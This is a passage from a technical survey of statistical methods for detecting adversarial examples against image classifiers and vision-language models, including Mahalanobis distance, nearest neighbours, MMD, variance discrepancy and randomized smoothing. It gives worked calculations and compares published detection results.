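Euclidean distance treats all directions alike, though clean features vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, correct for this with the Mahalanobis distance. They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

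d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Suppose clean features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and the two are uncorrelated. A point 5 units from the class average scores (5/10)² = 0.25 if it lies in the wide direction and (5/1)² = 25 if it lies in the narrow one. The score is therefore suited to detecting the kind of attack that Tanay and Griffin describe, which moves an input a short way along a direction in which clean data hardly vary.

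For each layer, the full method finds the nearest class, changes the input slightly to reduce the distance to that class, and measures the distance again. Lee and colleagues found that this adjustment helps separate unusual inputs from ordinary ones. A logistic regression then weights the layers. On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer ResNet, a common image network, the method had an AUC of 0.958 against C&W, compared with 0.822 for LID. When trained on FGSM alone, it still reached 0.939 against C&W, but its AUC against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, fell from 0.916 to 0.781.

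The score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such a model gives the same formula for class probabilities as a softmax layer. Other distributions also give that formula, so the features of a softmax classifier need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues also report that assigning each image to its nearest class by Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. But this accuracy mostly reflects how well the model separates the classes, whereas detection depends on how well it describes the outer edges of each class.

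Later work uses the same distance but estimates the covariance differently. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, object that a shared covariance ignores differences between classes and that a few bad training examples can distort it. Outliers inflate the estimated variance, which makes real displacements look small. They give each class its own covariance, with a component common to all classes, and fit it to the most tightly grouped subset of examples.

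Mahalanobis distance can also detect inputs for which the network's output looks normal. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests an unusual attack with large perturbations on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, Mahalanobis distance flagged every attacked image, while two scores computed from the logits flagged none. However, large perturbations are the easiest case for a distance score.

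### Nearest neighbours

The simplest score is the average distance to the k nearest clean examples, which is 2.33 for input A and 3.5 for input B. It requires no bandwidth or Gaussian assumption. *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack* (2019) uses it to measure how far test images lie from the training data and reports that the choice of k makes little difference.

Papernot and McDaniel's Deep k-NN checks whether the labels of an input's nearest training examples agree with the network's prediction. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) turns this check into a detector and compares it with LID, Mahalanobis distance and the paper's own method, NNIF. NNIF first estimates which training images most helped the network reach its prediction. These images tend to be close neighbours of the input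 in feature space if the input is clean, but not if it is adversarial. The table gives AUCs for three of the six attacks tested, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Detector | DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | C&W, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool, CIFAR-100 | C&W, CIFAR-100 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 0.958 | 0.969 | 0.868 | 0.767 | 0.938 | 0.738 |
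| LID | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.932 | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.737 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.621 | 0.744 | 0.785 |
| NNIF | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.772 | 0.965 | 0.966 |

All four detectors did well on ten classes. On 100 classes, LID was close to chance against DeepFool, and Mahalanobis distance was not much better. The reference batch probably explains part of LID's poor result. With 100 classes, a random batch of 100 images contains on average one image per class, so even a clean input's nearest neighbours come almost entirely from other classes, which makes the input look like an outlier. NNIF did best on 100 classes, but it needs a lot of computation because it has to estimate the influence of thousands of training images on every new input.

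The early results also depend heavily on the experimental set-up. Lee and colleagues report an AUC of 0.822 for LID against C&W on CIFAR-10, while Cohen and colleagues report 0.978, although both used a 34-layer ResNet. A difference of a few points between detectors in any one of these papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### The same scores on vision-language models

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues returned to these scores in July 2026 and applied them to models that process images and text together. CLIP turns an image and a caption into separate vectors, or embeddings, and compares them. ALBEF and TCL add an encoder that fuses the two into one representation. These models classify an image by picking the best match among captions like "a photo of a cat".

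Their theory starts from the observation that the embeddings of these models are concentrated along a few directions, more so than those of an ordinary image classifier. They assume that clean and adversarial embeddings are both Gaussian, and that clean ones lie within a distance α of a manifold. They justify the Gaussian assumption by saying that data often look Gaussian within a small neighbourhood, even when the whole distribution does not. An attacker who wants to make the two distributions as different as possible then turns a clean embedding z into

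z′ = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹ z,

where Σ is the covariance of the clean embeddings, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Along a direction with variance s, this multiplies the coordinate by λ/(s + λ). With λ = 1, a coordinate with variance 9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 99% of it. The rarely used direction thus makes up a larger share of the result.

That is a weaker conclusion than the theory needs. The rare direction's share grows, but its coordinate shrinks like all the others. The main theorem states that an adversarial embedding is farther on average from random clean embeddings than its original is, assuming that adversarial embeddings are more than 3α from the manifold. This assumption is not sufficient as stated. If the clean embeddings form a long, thin strip, a point just above the middle of the strip is closer on average to the clean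 embeddings than a point at its end. The theory is better read as a motivation for the scores than as a guarantee that they work.

The measurements are more convincing. They come from the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Adversarial embeddings had more of their energy (squared length) than clean embeddings in the directions that clean embeddings use least, and the ten main directions of the clean data reconstructed them less accurately. But the clean and adversarial distributions differed most along the main directions, so the attack also shifted embeddings within the part of the space that clean data occupy.

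The detectors compare each image with a random batch of clean ones, 128 for CLIP and 64 for ALBEF, and k-NN uses the ten nearest. The perturbation budget is 8/255. These AUCs are for ImageNet and for attackers who ignore the detector. They drop considerably when attackers take the detector into account.

| Score | CLIP (ResNet-50), attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on fused representation |
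|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 0.9965 | 0.9860 | 0.5192 |
| LID | 0.9931 | 0.9185 | 0.7877 |
| Kernel density | 0.9872 | 0.9678 | 0.6683 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.9662 | 0.9994 | 0.8141 |

When the attack targets ALBEF's fused representation, k-NN falls from near-perfect detection to little better than guessing. To catch 95% of these attacks, it would have to flag 94% of clean images. This happens because k-NN measures distance in the image encoder's output, while the attack is optimised to change the output of the later, fused encoder. A small change in the image embedding can be enough to do this, and it need not move the embedding farther from those of other images, so distance measured there may not reveal the attack.

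The choice of distance also matters. LID has access to the fused layer, which may explain why it does better than k-NN. But Mahalanobis distance does even better using only the image encoder, so the image embeddings must contain some trace of the attack, probably in directions that Euclidean distance gives little weight. k-NN does detect this attack on CIFAR-10, where its AUC is 0.9927. With 1,000 classes, however, a batch of 64 images will rarely include the class of the input, so clean images are also far from their neighbours.

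In image-text retrieval, where the model matches pictures with captions, k-NN did worse than chance on TCL when the attack targeted the fused representation, with an AUC of 0.329 on one dataset and 0.339 on another. The attacked images therefore tended to lie closer to clean ones than untouched images did. A detector that flags only unusually large distances would miss most of them.

### Lower dimension in gradient space

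Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) report in *GradID* that the gradients of a set of adversarial examples have a lower intrinsic dimension than those of a clean set, whereas LID is higher for adversarial examples. Each input yields one gradient vector, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final layer's weights. The researchers hypothesize that adversarial examples sit in steep, narrow parts of the loss surface, which restricts their gradients to fewer directions.

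This is compatible with Ma and colleagues, because LID measures where one input lies relative to its clean neighbours, while GradID's hypothesis concerns where adversarial gradients lie relative to each other. A tight cluster of points some distance from the clean data can have a low dimension of its own even when each point has a high LID relative to the clean data.

To test a single input, GradID adds the input's gradient to a reference set of clean gradients (50 in one experiment) and estimates the dimension of the enlarged set. It flags the input if the result falls below the 10th or above the 90th percentile of the values for clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, this detected between 92.7% of attacks (DeepFool) and 100% (PGD and C&W). On COCO, a collection of larger photographs, it detected between 85.4% and 95.3%.

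Those rates look better than they are, partly because thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles flag about 20% of clean inputs by construction, which is far too many for most uses. More seriously, the algorithm uses the input's true label. The final-layer gradient for class c is the feature vector multiplied by p_c − 1 if c is the true class and by p_c otherwise, where p_c is the probability the network gives class c. The multiplier for the true class is therefore −0.01 when the network gives that class a probability of 0.99, and −0.99 when an attack lowers the probability to 0.01. The gradient thus reveals whether the network is wrong, which an operator would not know. Razmjoo and colleagues found that the average length of the gradients often failed to separate clean from adversarial batches, so their method may well use more than gradient length. But if the algorithm used the predicted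 label instead, a confident wrong answer would produce a gradient almost as small as a confident correct one, and the published detection rates do not measure how GradID would perform in that case.

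## Comparing the feature spread of a batch with that of clean data

Most batch tests for adversarial examples use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole distributions. A newer statistic, the variance discrepancy (VD), compares only the spread of the batch's features with that of clean data. In small batches, VD has detected attacks that MMD often missed.

### Kernels and MMD

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two points are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/b²), where d is the distance between the points and b is the bandwidth. The kernel density score adds up this same function. With b = 2, the similarity is 0.78 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.02 at distance 4. People often set b to the median distance between the data points.

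MMD combines three average similarities:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent clean examples, y and y′ are independent queries, and E denotes the average. If queries and clean examples have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and MMD is zero. If the queries have moved away from the clean data, similarity between the two groups is low and MMD is large.

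The "mean" in the name refers to an average of vectors. A kernel implicitly turns each point into a vector in a space with many dimensions, often infinitely many, and MMD is the distance between the average vector of the clean examples and that of the queries. With a Gaussian kernel, each point's vector is a small bump centred on that point, so the average vector is a smoothed version of the whole distribution. Two distributions then have the same average vector only if they are identical, so MMD can detect differences in spread and shape as well as shifts of the centre.

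MMD therefore responds to a change of spread even when the centre stays put. Makigusa (2020), in *Two-sample test based on maximum variance discrepancy*, derives an exact formula for normal distributions. Suppose clean values have mean 0 and variance 1, and queries have mean t and variance s. In one dimension, with the kernel exp(−d²/4), the formula becomes

MMD² = 1/√2 + 1/√(1 + s) − 2 exp(−t²/(6 + 2s))/√(1.5 + s/2).

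If the queries have the same mean but twice the standard deviation (t = 0, s = 4), the result is 0.707 + 0.447 − 1.069 = 0.085. Moving the mean by 0.7 standard deviations without changing the spread gives about the same value.

### MMD as a detector of attacks

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution from the training data, because the classifier would otherwise label them correctly. A test whose power approaches 1 as the sample size grows should then detect them given enough examples, and the practical question is how many it needs.

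They applied MMD with a Gaussian kernel directly to the inputs, which were MNIST digits, descriptions of Android apps and medical measurements. They ran each test 200 times and counted an attack as confidently detected only if every run rejected the null hypothesis. Fifty adversarial examples were usually enough. On MNIST, detecting an attack on a linear classifier took only 10, while detecting JSMA, which alters a few well-chosen pixels, took 100. Even with 500 examples, the test missed a decision-tree attack that changed one pixel on average. Testing each class separately often reduced the number of examples needed, for instance from 50 to 10 for FGSM on the Android data.

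These results provide little evidence about small perturbations of photographs, because the FGSM attack was on MNIST digits and had a budget of 0.275, or about 70/255. Harmless changes also produced larger MMD values than the attacks. MMD was 0.105 for untouched digits, 0.603 for FGSM at that budget, and 1.021 for blurred digits.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tried the same test in 2017 and found that it usually accepted adversarial images as clean. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, and the test failed again. They attribute the failures to how people had used MMD, and propose semantic-aware MMD (SAMMD), which makes three changes.

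The most important change is to the kernel. SAMMD compares the features that the attacked classifier computes, and not only the pixels. Its kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − β) s(x, y) + β] q(x, y),

where s is a Gaussian kernel on the features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves and β is a constant between 0 and 1. The factor q ensures that MMD is still zero only for identical distributions, since two different images can have the same features.

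SAMMD also tunes β and the two bandwidths to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, a ratio that largely determines the test's power in large samples. To keep the tuning from biasing the test, SAMMD tunes on one part of the query batch and tests on the other. This split leaves plenty of queries for both steps in a batch of 500, but very few in a batch of ten.

The last change accounts for dependence between adversarial images. An attacker may produce several adversarial images from one photograph, and these resemble each other more than independent images would. When Gao and colleagues compared batches of dependent adversarial images with each other, an ordinary MMD test rejected more than 5% of the time even though the distributions were the same. They replaced the shuffling with the "wild bootstrap", which multiplies the terms of the statistic by correlated random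 numbers.

Dependence among adversarial queries matters less for detecting attacks than they suggest, because an alarm on an adversarial batch is correct even if dependence helped to cause it. Dependence among clean queries is more worrying. A batch test may well flag twenty harmless photographs of the same cat, because they vary much less than twenty random images from the reference set.

With 500 images per batch and a budget of 8/255, SAMMD had higher power than the other tests against all six attacks. Gao and colleagues also tried MMD on two kinds of per-example score, local intrinsic dimensionality and Mahalanobis distance. Both versions flagged far more than 5% of clean batches, which the paper attributes to the scores' sensitivity to any perturbation. Sensitivity alone should not cause this, because a permutation test on independent clean inputs keeps its false-alarm rate whatever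 statistic it uses. The false alarms may instead have arisen because the two sets of clean images were processed differently.

### Why a successful attack must change the distribution

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, published as *One Stone, Two Birds*, give a theoretical reason to expect a difference between clean and adversarial distributions. For a classifier with two classes they prove that

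error rate on adversarial inputs ≤ error rate on clean inputs + d₁,

where d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of inputs. The reason is simple. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of clean inputs and 80% of attacked ones. The set of inputs that it mislabels then has probability 0.05 under one distribution and 0.80 under the other, so the distributions differ by at least 0.75 on that set. The argument assumes that the attack never changes an input's correct label.

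An attacker who makes the two distributions more alike must therefore eventually give up some success. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this explains why batch tests hold up against attackers who know about them. But the bound does not guarantee that any practical test will detect the attack. The attack is revealed by the set of mislabelled inputs, which a defender cannot identify without the correct labels. Zhang and colleagues note that d₁ is very hard to estimate from samples, and they use MMD instead. The bound does not apply to MMD, which can be small while d₁ is large.

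The method first tunes SAMMD's kernel on known clean and adversarial examples. It then trains a second network, a denoiser, to turn adversarial images into ones that have a low MMD from clean images and that the classifier labels correctly. In use, a batch that passes the MMD test goes straight to the classifier, and a batch that fails goes through the denoiser first. The operator therefore doesn't have to throw away the clean images in a flagged batch, as they would with a batch test alone.

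### Variance discrepancy

Zhou and colleagues propose to measure spread directly. The spread of the clean distribution is the average similarity of an example to itself minus the average similarity of two independent examples:

V_clean = E[k(f(x), f(x))] − E[k(f(x), f(x′))],

where f(x) is the feature vector of x. The definition of V_query is the same with queries in place of clean examples, and the variance discrepancy is

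VD = (V_clean − V_query)².

With a Gaussian kernel, every point has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs. It is 0 if all the points coincide and close to 1 if they are all far apart relative to the bandwidth. The spread is the variance in the kernel's vector space, which is the average squared distance of the vectors from their mean.

A small example with the kernel exp(−d²/4) shows the calculation. The clean examples have the one-dimensional features 0, 1 and 2, and the queries have −1, 1 and 3. Both sets are centred on 1, but the queries are twice as far apart as the clean examples.

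| | Distances between pairs | Similarities | Average similarity | Estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.779, 0.779, 0.368 | 0.642 | 0.358 |
| Queries: −1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 4 | 0.368, 0.368, 0.018 | 0.251 | 0.749 |

The spreads differ by 0.390, so VD is 0.390² = 0.152.

MMD also uses the average similarity between clean examples and queries, which is 0.562 over the nine possible pairs. The usual estimate of MMD² is then 0.642 + 0.251 − 2 × 0.562 = −0.23. The true value is never negative, but this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many samples, and it can fall below zero for individual samples. Here the value 1 occurs in both sets, which adds a similarity of 1 to the comparison between them, while the averages within each set leave out each point's similarity to itself.

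The result changes if we treat the six numbers as the whole distributions instead of samples from them. A clean example is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so two independent examples coincide a third of the time. This raises the average similarities within the sets to 0.761 and 0.501, and MMD² is 0.761 + 0.501 − 2 × 0.562 = 0.137. MMD responds to this difference in spread, but a sample of three is too small for the estimate to show it.

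It is also too small for VD. There are ten ways to divide the six points into two groups of three. In four of them, including the real division, VD is at least 0.152, and in eight the MMD estimate is at least as high as it is for the real division, so neither test would flag the queries.

### When VD has an advantage over MMD

Zhou and colleagues describe MMD as insensitive to the uncertainty patterns of adversarial examples. When they plotted MMD against spread for clean and adversarial batches, the two groups overlapped considerably in MMD but separated clearly in spread. This is good evidence about small samples, but it does not show that MMD ignores spread. It would be better to compare how clearly each statistic stands out from its own sampling noise.

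The size of the signal depends on where the queries lie. When the queries are more widely spread than the clean data, the difference in spread exceeds MMD² if a query is, on average, more similar to a clean example than to another query. In the example, treating the points as the whole distributions, those similarities are 0.562 and 0.501. The difference in spread is 0.26, about twice the MMD² of 0.137. VD squares this difference, but this does not affect a permutation test because squaring preserves the order of the values.

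A test's power depends on the noise in its estimate as well as the size of its signal. For the normal distributions above, where the queries have twice the standard deviation, the difference in spread is also about 0.26. With batches of ten queries and unlimited clean examples, this difference is about 3.0 times the standard deviation of its estimate on clean batches, while MMD² is about 2.7 times the standard deviation of its own estimate. VD is only slightly better in this simple case, so its large advantage on image features must depend on how those features are arranged.

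### Which changes VD detects and which it misses

VD squares the difference because an attack can increase or decrease the spread. If an attack sends images of one class towards many different wrong classes, or off the data manifold in different directions, their features are likely to spread out. If it sends images of many classes towards the same wrong class, their features may bunch together. For example, queries at 0.9, 1 and 1.1 have an estimated spread of 0.005, which gives a VD of 0.125 against the clean examples 0, 1 and 2.

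VD's most serious weakness is that it uses only similarities within each set and never compares a query with a clean example. Queries at 10, 11 and 12 have the same spread as clean examples at 0, 1 and 2, so VD is zero even though the queries are far from all the clean data and the MMD² estimate is 1.28. VD therefore measures only part of global uncertainty, since it responds to how widely the features are spread but not to how far they have moved. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that VD does not target such shifts and suggest adding MMD to cover them.

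VD can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose clean features vary widely in one direction and little in another, and an attack swaps the two. The distances between pairs of queries keep the same distribution, so VD is zero. VD is also zero if an attack tightens each predicted class's cluster but moves the clusters apart just enough to keep the average similarity unchanged.

Very wide spreads are hard to tell apart because similarity cannot fall below zero. In Zhou and colleagues' toy experiment with a straight decision boundary, VD rose from 0.06 to 0.15 when the queries' spread doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, but only to 0.22 when the spread doubled again to 0.4.

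### Comparing all directions of variation

Makigusa's maximum variance discrepancy (MVD) avoids some of these cancellations. VD adds up the variance in all directions of the kernel's vector space and compares the two totals. MVD compares the full covariance, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction and how the directions vary together, so it would detect the swap that VD misses.

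Makigusa motivates MVD partly by showing that multiplying the kernel by a large constant can make MVD larger than MMD. This is a weak argument that MVD gives a better test, because the constant also scales up MVD's values on clean data, and the threshold rises with them.

The extra detail makes MVD harder to estimate from a small batch. Zhou and colleagues compared MVD with VD on the same adversarial examples, features, kernel and random shuffles, using 50 clean examples and 50 queries.

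| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Power of VD | Power of MVD |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.453 | 0.432 |
| FGSM | 0.957 | 0.522 |
| PGD | 0.597 | 0.455 |
| AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.947 |

VD had higher power than MVD in every case, though the margin was small against C&W. MVD also took 1.8 times as long to run. These attacks evidently changed the total spread enough that, with 50 examples, measuring it alone worked better. MVD would presumably have higher power against an attack that changed the directions of variation but not the total spread.

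### How few queries VD needs

Zhou and colleagues' main experiments use a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They attack all 10,000 test images and draw their query batches from the adversarial examples that fool the classifier. The iterative attacks take five steps of ε/5 each, so a pixel changes by the full ε only if every step pushes it in the same direction. In the standard tests, every query in the batch is adversarial, which is the easiest case for a batch test. Each reported power is an average over 1,000 batches at a 5% false-alarm rate.

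VD uses a Gaussian kernel on the features and, unlike SAMMD, needs no training. The kernel's bandwidth seems to matter little. When Zhou and colleagues varied it from a quarter of the median-based value to four times that, VD's power changed by only 0.002.

The next table gives the power against PGD with a budget of 4/255. MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are MMD tests that combine several kernels, so the result does not depend on the choice of a single kernel.

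| Test | 10 queries | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.292 | 0.486 | 0.650 | 0.756 | 0.832 |
| MMDAgg | 0.342 | 0.476 | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.912 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.524 | 0.892 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MMD-DUAL | 0.752 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| VD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With only ten queries, VD flagged essentially every adversarial batch, while MMD-DUAL flagged three in four and SAMMD fewer than one in three. The MMD tests also detect this attack, but they need more data. Their power rose steadily with more queries, and two of them reached 1.000 by 40 queries.

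The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to MMD. Zhou and colleagues limited each multi-kernel test to two kernels, to match the two statistics in their own combined test, and these tests might do better with more. SAMMD's results also vary between experiments. Its power against PGD with 50 queries is 0.832 here but 0.562 in another of the paper's experiments with the same classifier and budget, so its exact figures deserve little weight. Still, this variation is far too small to explain the gap at ten queries.

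VD's perfect score applies only to this attack at this perturbation budget. In the comparison with MVD, VD's power against PGD was only 0.597, even with 50 queries. Zhou and colleagues do not state the perturbation budget for each attack in that comparison, but PGD's was presumably smaller than 4/255. Batches that mix a few adversarial examples with many clean ones are even harder to detect.

VD is also fast. A test with 50 clean examples and 50 queries took 0.016 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.024 for SAMMD. On ImageNet, with larger photographs and a larger network, VD took 0.015 seconds and SAMMD 0.097. The permutation test adds little time because it calculates the similarity of each pair once, and each shuffle only regroups the stored values. An operator could therefore run VD on every short window of incoming queries if the classifier's features are available.

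## Why nearness to a decision boundary changes the response to noise

Random noise of a fixed size pushes an input across a nearby decision boundary more often than across a distant one. The difference is easy to calculate for a flat boundary, and the result shows which attacks leave a local signal.

### The flip rate at a flat boundary

Suppose that an input x lies at distance r from a flat boundary in pixel space, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. A detector adds Gaussian noise η, which changes every pixel value independently by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points straight across the boundary. Noise parallel to the boundary can't change the label, so the label flips exactly when u · η is greater than r. The component of this noise along any fixed direction is itself normal with standard deviation σ, so

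P(flip) = P(u · η > r) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The number of pixels does not appear in the formula.

The table gives flip rates for σ = 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Distance r to the boundary | r/σ | Share of noisy copies that change label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 26.2% |
| 0.05 | 1.59 | 5.55% |
| 0.10 | 3.19 | 0.07% |
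| 0.25 | 7.97 | less than one in 10¹⁵ |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the noise vector has a typical length of σ√3072, or 1.74. That is about 35 times the distance to the boundary when r = 0.05, yet more than 94% of noisy copies keep their label because almost all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary. With 50 noisy copies, the chance of at least one label flip is 94% at r = 0.05 but only about 4% at r = 0.10.

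Near a decision boundary, noise is more likely to change the label and changes the softmax probabilities more, but it does not necessarily change the logits more. If the gap between two logits is a linear function of the pixels, noise changes it by the same typical amount at every input. The softmax function converts equal changes in the gap into unequal changes in probability. A change of 0.1 in the gap moves the winning class's probability by about 0.025 at a tie, 0.010 when the gap is 2, and 0.0002 when it is 6. A detector that measures changes in logits or features therefore also needs the network to respond to noise differently at different inputs, which only a nonlinear network can do.

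### Random noise and the worst direction

Random noise almost never points straight at the decision boundary, but an attacker can choose a perturbation that does. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) show in *Robustness of classifiers* that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance r from an image, the distance to it along a random line is of the order of √d · r, where d is the number of dimensions. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an image 0.05 units from the boundary is typically about 2.8 units or more from it along a random line. Clean images can therefore withstand a lot of random noise even when a tiny adversarial perturbation would change their label.

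They also considered an attacker who can use only directions in a random subspace of dimension m. The shortest perturbation that changes the label is then about √(d/m) · r long. With 1% of the dimensions, it is only about ten times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. They tested this prediction on four networks, with 1,000 random images for each. At m = d/100, the measured length averaged between 1.04 and 1.10 times the predicted length.

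Their proof also covers curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very low. For one random direction in CIFAR-10 and r = 0.05, the radius of curvature must be at least 768 units. The space of possible images is a cube with sides of length 1 and a longest diagonal of only 55 units, so in practice the boundary has to be flat. The evidence that the result applies to real networks therefore comes mainly from measurements. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to other random changes, such as sparse noise and the rounding of pixel values, so the relation is not limited to Gaussian noise.

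### Do clean images follow the flat formula?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues tested the formula for a flat boundary on real classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabels 1% of noisy copies. A flat boundary would lie 2.33σ from the image. They compared this distance with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find, and the two were close for most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

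The agreement is only approximate. For one photograph of a panda, a network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to that class, but a targeted attack reached it at 0.189. An untargeted attack reached a different wrong class at 0.024, so the flip rate for one class is a poor guide to how close the others are.

An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception. The training made it more resistant to small perturbations but no better at classifying noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is not close to linear. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network also did not fit the formula, because its boundaries were farther away than the formula predicted from its errors on noisy images.

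Part of the argument holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of a clean image, with μ below one half, then at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified input. This follows from a classical inequality for Gaussian distributions. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, so the original image could be farther from any misclassified input.

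### Randomized smoothing

The flat formula also underlies a well-known guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a "smoothed" one, which returns the label that the original classifier gives most often to noisy copies of the input. If the top class receives a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up a share p_B, the smoothed label cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

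R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two classes this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the flip formula solved for r.

The proof for two classes finds the lowest share of votes the top class could get at a shifted point x + δ, given only its share p_A at x. Among all classifiers with that share at x, the one that gives the top class the fewest votes at x + δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so any other boundary shape allows at least the same radius. For example, if 94.45% of noisy copies keep their label at σ = 8/255, the smoothed label cannot change within a distance of 0.05. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from the same certificate and notes that more consistent predictions under noise give a larger radius.

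This guarantee does not imply that clean inputs are stable or that adversarial ones are unstable. It applies to the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still change its label inside the radius. It also ensures only that the label is constant, not that it is correct, so an adversarial example deep inside the wrong class can have a large radius too. The theorem doesn't ensure that p_A is high for clean inputs either. On ordinary ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure abstained for lack of a clear majority 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. That network had been trained on noisy images, and an ordinary network would probably do worse.

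The theorem is useful for detection when the smoothed classifier gives a clean image and its adversarial version different labels. The safe regions around the two images then cannot overlap, so their radii add up to at most the length of the adversarial perturbation. If that length is 0.1, at least one of the images has a radius of 0.05 or less, and at least 5.55% of its noisy copies must change label at σ = 8/255. This holds for a boundary of any shape.

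The theorem does not determine whether the clean image or the adversarial one is unstable. With a longer perturbation, both can be stable. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 4/255 per pixel value allows a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 0.87. The two images could then each lie 0.4 from the boundary, and noise with σ = 8/255 would almost never change the predicted class of either.

### Attacks that stop at the boundary and attacks that go deeper

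He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured how much larger a perturbation an attacker needs for an adversarial example to withstand noise. They compared the C&W attack at margin κ = 0, which barely crosses the boundary, with their own attack, which was designed to withstand random noise. The defence classified 100 noisy copies of each image, with every pixel value changed by up to 0.02, and took a majority vote. The table shows results for 100 CIFAR-10 test images and a normally trained network, with the average perturbations converted to Euclidean length.

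| Input | Length of perturbation | Correct without noise | Correct by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 96% | 93% |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 0.18 | 0% | 71% |
| Noise-resistant attack | 0.25 | 0% | 5% |
| FGSM | 1.74 | 17% | 16% |

The vote recovered the correct label for most of the C&W examples but very few of the noise-resistant ones, even though the noise-resistant perturbations were only 0.07 longer on average. The formula for a flat boundary makes this plausible. The noise in this test has a standard deviation of about 0.0115 in any direction, so moving an extra 0.07 straight into the wrong class would put the input nearly six standard deviations past the boundary.

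C&W with a high margin of κ = 40 needed a longer perturbation, averaging 0.62, but this is still less than the 0.87 that a budget of 4/255 allows. An attacker with a typical budget can therefore often push an input well past the boundary. FGSM's single large step has the same effect.

He and colleagues measured the distance from the noise-resistant examples to the decision boundary along 1,000 random directions and found that these examples were still less stable than clean images. A classifier trained on the distances and the neighbouring classes distinguished the two with 90.4% accuracy. But the attack was designed only to survive small amounts of noise, and they warn that a more sophisticated one might better imitate the surroundings of a clean image.

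The C&W results also show a limit of the flat formula. An input that has crossed a flat boundary, however slightly, keeps its new label in at least half of its noisy copies, so a majority vote should return the wrong class. But the vote corrected 71% of the C&W examples. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, sampled 10,000 points around each of 27 adversarial versions of one image and similarly found that, for most versions, the majority of the points received the original, correct label. The boundary near these examples must therefore be curved, or the wrong region must be thin.

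### Curved boundaries

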